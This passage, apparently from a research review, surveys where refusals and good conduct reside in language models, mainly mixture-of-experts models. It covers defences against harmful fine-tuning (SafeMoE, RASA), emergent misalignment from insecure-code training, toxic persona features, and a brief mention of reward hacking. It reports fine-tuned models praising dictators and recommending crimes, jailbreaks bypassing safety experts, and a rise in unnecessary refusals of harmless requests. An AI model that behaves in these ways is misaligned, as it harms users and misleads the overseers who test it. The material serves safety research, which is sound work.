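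Roland and colleagues regard this as a small but potentially important difference between the methods, since GRAM can stop labelled papers from updating the core. In their test on children's stories, blocking such updates made removal more thorough but somewhat reduced general performance. However, the core can still learn the same facts from general biology texts. Neither team tested the other's method, and NULLs have been tested only in 1-billion-parameter models without post-training. Post-training could move facts from the sinks into the backbone.

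## Refusals and misconduct: behaviour in few or in shared parameters

Removing virology from a model does not make the rest of it behave well, so developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to give honest, harmless answers on every subject. In several MoEs, refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on a small share of the experts (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*). By contrast, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its answers on many subjects.

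A developer can weaken refusals by accident when they depend on a few experts. *SafeStart* (2026) describes how this can happen when operators run fewer experts per token to save time. Moral concepts in general seem less concentrated than refusals. *Output Dilution* (2026) found no "moral experts" that a developer could prune, fine-tune or monitor.

### Keeping harmful requests on their usual route

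Fine-tuning changes which experts process a harmful request, even when the training data are harmless. Kim and colleagues measure this change, which they call safety routing drift, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the original router's weight for expert $i$ and $q_i$ is its weight after fine-tuning. Suppose the original router gives three experts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, the drift is only 0.007. If it swaps the first two, the drift is 0.63. In three MoEs, drift grew during fine-tuning and correlated strongly with how often the model gave unsafe answers.

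Their defence, SafeMoE, works in three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, the developer records the router's weights in every layer at the last token of 100 harmful requests.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on the new task as usual.
3. Once per pass through the data, the developer also trains the model on the 100 requests to bring the router's weights back towards the recorded ones.

Kim and colleagues tested SafeMoE on eight MoEs with 7 to 141 billion parameters. The table shows five of the larger ones, which they fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples. Each cell gives the values for the original model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model after fine-tuning with SafeMoE.

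| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 → 84 → 7 | 85.4 → 77.5 → 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 → 67 → 4 | 89.6 → 89.1 → 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 → 83 → 2 | 83.3 → 80.7 → 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 → 79 → 3 | 90.4 → 89.5 → 89.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 → 78 → 8 | 78.9 → 66.5 → 78.4 |

The researchers fine-tuned the three smaller models on 500 harmful examples mixed with 5,000 examples of an ordinary task. When the task was summarising dialogues, OLMoE gave unsafe answers 62% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 5% of the time with SafeMoE. When the task was writing database queries, the rates were 64% and 17%. SafeMoE lowered performance on either task by at most about one point and added about 2% to training time.

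The method also worked when fine-tuning updated all the weights, reducing OLMoE's unsafe answers from 58% to 2%. Kim and colleagues infer that routing is central to safety, because the model stayed mostly safe even though the harmful examples could change every expert. But the penalty also trains the earlier layers that produce the router's input, so it may preserve the model's whole representation of a harmful request. Routing may be only part of what keeps the model safe.

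### Repairing the experts that fail

SafeMoE preserves a model's existing refusals but does not address jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary safety training can hide this weakness without fixing it. The model can learn to send jailbreak prompts to experts that already refuse, leaving the experts that used to answer them unchanged.

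Researchers trained OLMoE to refuse by updating all of its weights, and the model then responded harmlessly to 99% to 100% of jailbreak prompts. When they made it use the original model's routing while processing the prompt, the figure fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from the new routing.

Their alternative, RASA, repeats the following steps:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers, and select the experts that are active more often on the jailbreak version.
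2. Freeze the router and train only the selected experts to refuse.
3. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the jailbreak version like the plain request.

A model trained this way still gave harmless responses to 94–96% of jailbreak prompts after the original routing was restored. The table shows results after training on three kinds of jailbreak together. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

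| Model | Harmless responses to jailbreaks (%) | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 10–47 | 38 | 62 | 17 |
| OLMoE, RASA | 98–100 | 42 | 71 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4–9 | 74 | 94 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 100 | 81 | 92 | 24 |

Liang and colleagues do not regard the higher MMLU and GSM8K scores as real gains in ability, because RASA uses no general training data. They call the rise in unnecessary refusals modest, although in Qwen3 it was almost fivefold. Training all the weights was much worse, with models refusing 50% to 97% of harmless requests. The researchers also found the same routing shortcut in a third model, Mixtral-8x7B.

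Two further tests support the choice of experts. Resetting the repaired experts in OLMoE to their original weights lowered the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying just the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

However, the repair involves more than "a few experts". Liang and colleagues say they train 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but they also report selecting 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, all in the first six layers, which would be more than half of the experts in those layers. Kim and colleagues, also using OLMoE, found that protecting the routing in later layers was more effective. The two groups studied different threats, so neither result shows where refusal is located in general.

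RASA's effectiveness also depends on which jailbreaks the developer anticipates. After training against only one kind, Qwen3 resisted that kind every time but gave harmless responses to between 0% and 50% of prompts of the other two kinds. Even an extended version of RASA produced harmless responses only 45% to 55% of the time against attackers who adapted over a conversation.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

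In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers an ordinary coding request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code.

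Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

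*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not cause the broad misconduct. In the most informative control, the user asked for the same insecure code as teaching material for a security course, and the misconduct largely disappeared. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. The model also seems to learn from what the example implies about the assistant's intentions.

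This contrast is less clear in other models. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions trained on the teaching examples did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Emergent misalignment is unwanted transfer in the sense of section 1, because the gradient from insecure code partly points in a direction that also makes harmful answers more likely. Nadaf measured this before any fine-tuning. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the teaching version did, and the difference was about 7% of the effect they shared. But a step on ordinary chat moved it further than either, so the direction of the first step does not reliably distinguish harmful training data from harmless data.

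### A persona that many subjects share

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on one of the model's middle layers. They selected the 1,000 features that became most active after misaligned fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations. Ten had a strong effect on misconduct. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

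Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned versions. The same effect appeared after training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance, and when reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text. Strengthening a malicious one makes insecure code more probable, which lowers the training loss. The model uses the same persona on other subjects, so those answers change too.

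Studies from 2026 have extended these findings to open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found that strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

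Nadaf found evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. For each of four unrelated subjects, he summarised the differences as four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The directions overlapped across subjects 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

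One stable feature may not explain all emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while training all its weights on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment and reported that the effect was highly sensitive to small details of the training data.

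### Separate adapters and experts do not reliably contain misconduct

LoRA puts everything a model learns in fine-tuning into separate weights, yet the resulting misconduct can still affect every subject. Turner, Soligo and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. Such an adapter consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$, and changes the output of a weight matrix $W$ to

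$$(W + ab^{\top})x = Wx + a\,(b \cdot x).$$

The adapter always adds the same vector $a$, scaled by $b \cdot x$, where $x$ is the input. If $a$ strengthens a malicious persona and $b \cdot x$ is large on ordinary questions as well as coding requests, the adapter changes the answers to both while it is active, even though its weights are separate from the rest of the model's.

Training an adapter can cause more widespread misconduct than training all the weights. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% of the time when all the weights were trained. They suggest that a model with more freedom to change can learn the narrow task directly, whereas an adapter with limited capacity uses an existing persona. However, the two methods used different learning rates, and training all the weights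 on bad medical advice did cause broad misconduct.

Experts might contain misconduct better, since training on a coding example updates only the experts that process it. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* fine-tuned three MoEs on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, and found less emergent misalignment in models that use a smaller share of their experts. The models ranged from Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. But the three models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, including their training data, so the share of experts used may not explain the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found large differences in susceptibility among eight open models, and one, Qwen3.8-27B, was almost unaffected.

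Results differ for larger MoEs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Only two, the large MoEs Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, consistently showed emergent misalignment. Size appears to matter more than architecture. The misalignment tended to appear late in training, and in five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

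Attention weights, which are shared across all tokens, may explain why experts do not fully contain the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on different kinds of harmful advice and ranked each model's attention heads by their contribution to misconduct. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model. Replacing the contributions of each model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misconduct more than replacing those of random heads did.

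### Should knowledge be separate and conduct shared?

These findings suggest an argument for treating hazardous knowledge and good conduct differently:

1. Hazardous knowledge is narrow, and most users do not need it.
2. A developer can therefore keep it in separate parameters at little cost to other abilities.
3. Good conduct, such as honesty, must apply to every input.
4. The parameters responsible for it should therefore be shared across all inputs.

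The first premise is true of some subjects more than others, since virology overlaps with general biology and cybersecurity with ordinary code.

The second premise depends on how the developer trains the model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied finished models that nobody had designed for separation and found the reverse of what the argument recommends. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful responses but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to zero (roughly 70,000 to 140,000 weights in a 14-billion-parameter model) greatly reduced harmful responses, with limited damage to other abilities. The same method failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities.

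Deleting weights chosen for one type of harm, such as writing malware, also affected others, such as hate speech. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to carry out such requests. The deletion had disabled the behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. The separation was clearer in models with safety training, which suggests that this training helped to create it.

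These results are strong evidence against the idea that models naturally store knowledge in separate parameters and conduct in shared ones. They are weaker evidence against the argument as advice to developers, because SGTM and GRAM separate knowledge by controlling what the model learns from each text. Without such control, a developer should expect dangerous knowledge to be harder to isolate than the tendency to use it.

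The third premise is sound for honesty and for avoiding harm, but refusal is more complicated. A model has to check every request for danger but should refuse only a few, so the refusal itself could depend on parameters that are active only when needed. RASA's increase in unnecessary refusals shows the harm when refusal spreads too widely.

The fourth premise does not follow from the third, because "shared" can mean either that parameters run on every input or that the model uses them for several purposes. Good conduct requires only that the relevant parameters run whenever they are needed. A small block of weights could run on every token and only regulate conduct, just as a rank-1 adapter can make a model misbehave on every subject.

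An advantage of using the same parameters for many purposes is that good conduct can also transfer between subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared within 35 steps of four examples each. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced them to 0.5%. Developers may therefore not need examples of good conduct in every subject.

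The disadvantage is that later training on any subject can change a model's behaviour on every other subject, and testers may not notice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that training on harmless data, either mixed with the harmful data or added afterwards, can stop a model from misbehaving in standard tests but not in contexts that resemble the harmful data. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings. *An Emergent Mirage* also found that the apparent speed of repair in its experiments was largely due to differences in response length.

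### The case for a separate safety component

Developers could inspect, replace and retest a separate component. RASA provides some evidence that this can work, since copying the repaired experts alone restored most of the safety gain. BAR's safety expert can be upgraded without retraining the other experts. The case for separation is stronger for misconduct, because developers want to delete it. GRAFT used gradient routing to put reward hacking in a removable adapter. Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by deleting a small set of weights before fine-tuning, and the model could still learn the narrow behaviour, which Nadaf's intervention did not allow.

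A safety component that works when tested alone may fail in the full model. The router may not send a request to it, or other parts of the model may outweigh its output. Freezing its weights does not prevent this. LoRA freezes every original weight, including those that support good conduct, but a model can still become misaligned because the adapter changes the activations that those weights receive. To protect a safety component, a developer would also have to preserve the signals that reach it, as SafeMoE tries to do for routing.

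Conduct in shared parameters can also be inspected. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, before the standard tests detected any misconduct. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that weaken during training on bad advice, and this weakening could be a second warning sign. A developer can monitor such features without giving conduct its own weights, but results on steering conflict, so using the features to repair a model is less certain to work.

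A fair comparison would need two models with the same number of parameters, trained on the same data. One would learn good conduct throughout its weights, and the other mainly in a separate block that runs on every token. Researchers could then fine-tune both on insecure code, measure misconduct in unfamiliar contexts, and see how much training each needs to recover. They would also have to check how often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would look safe on the other tests.
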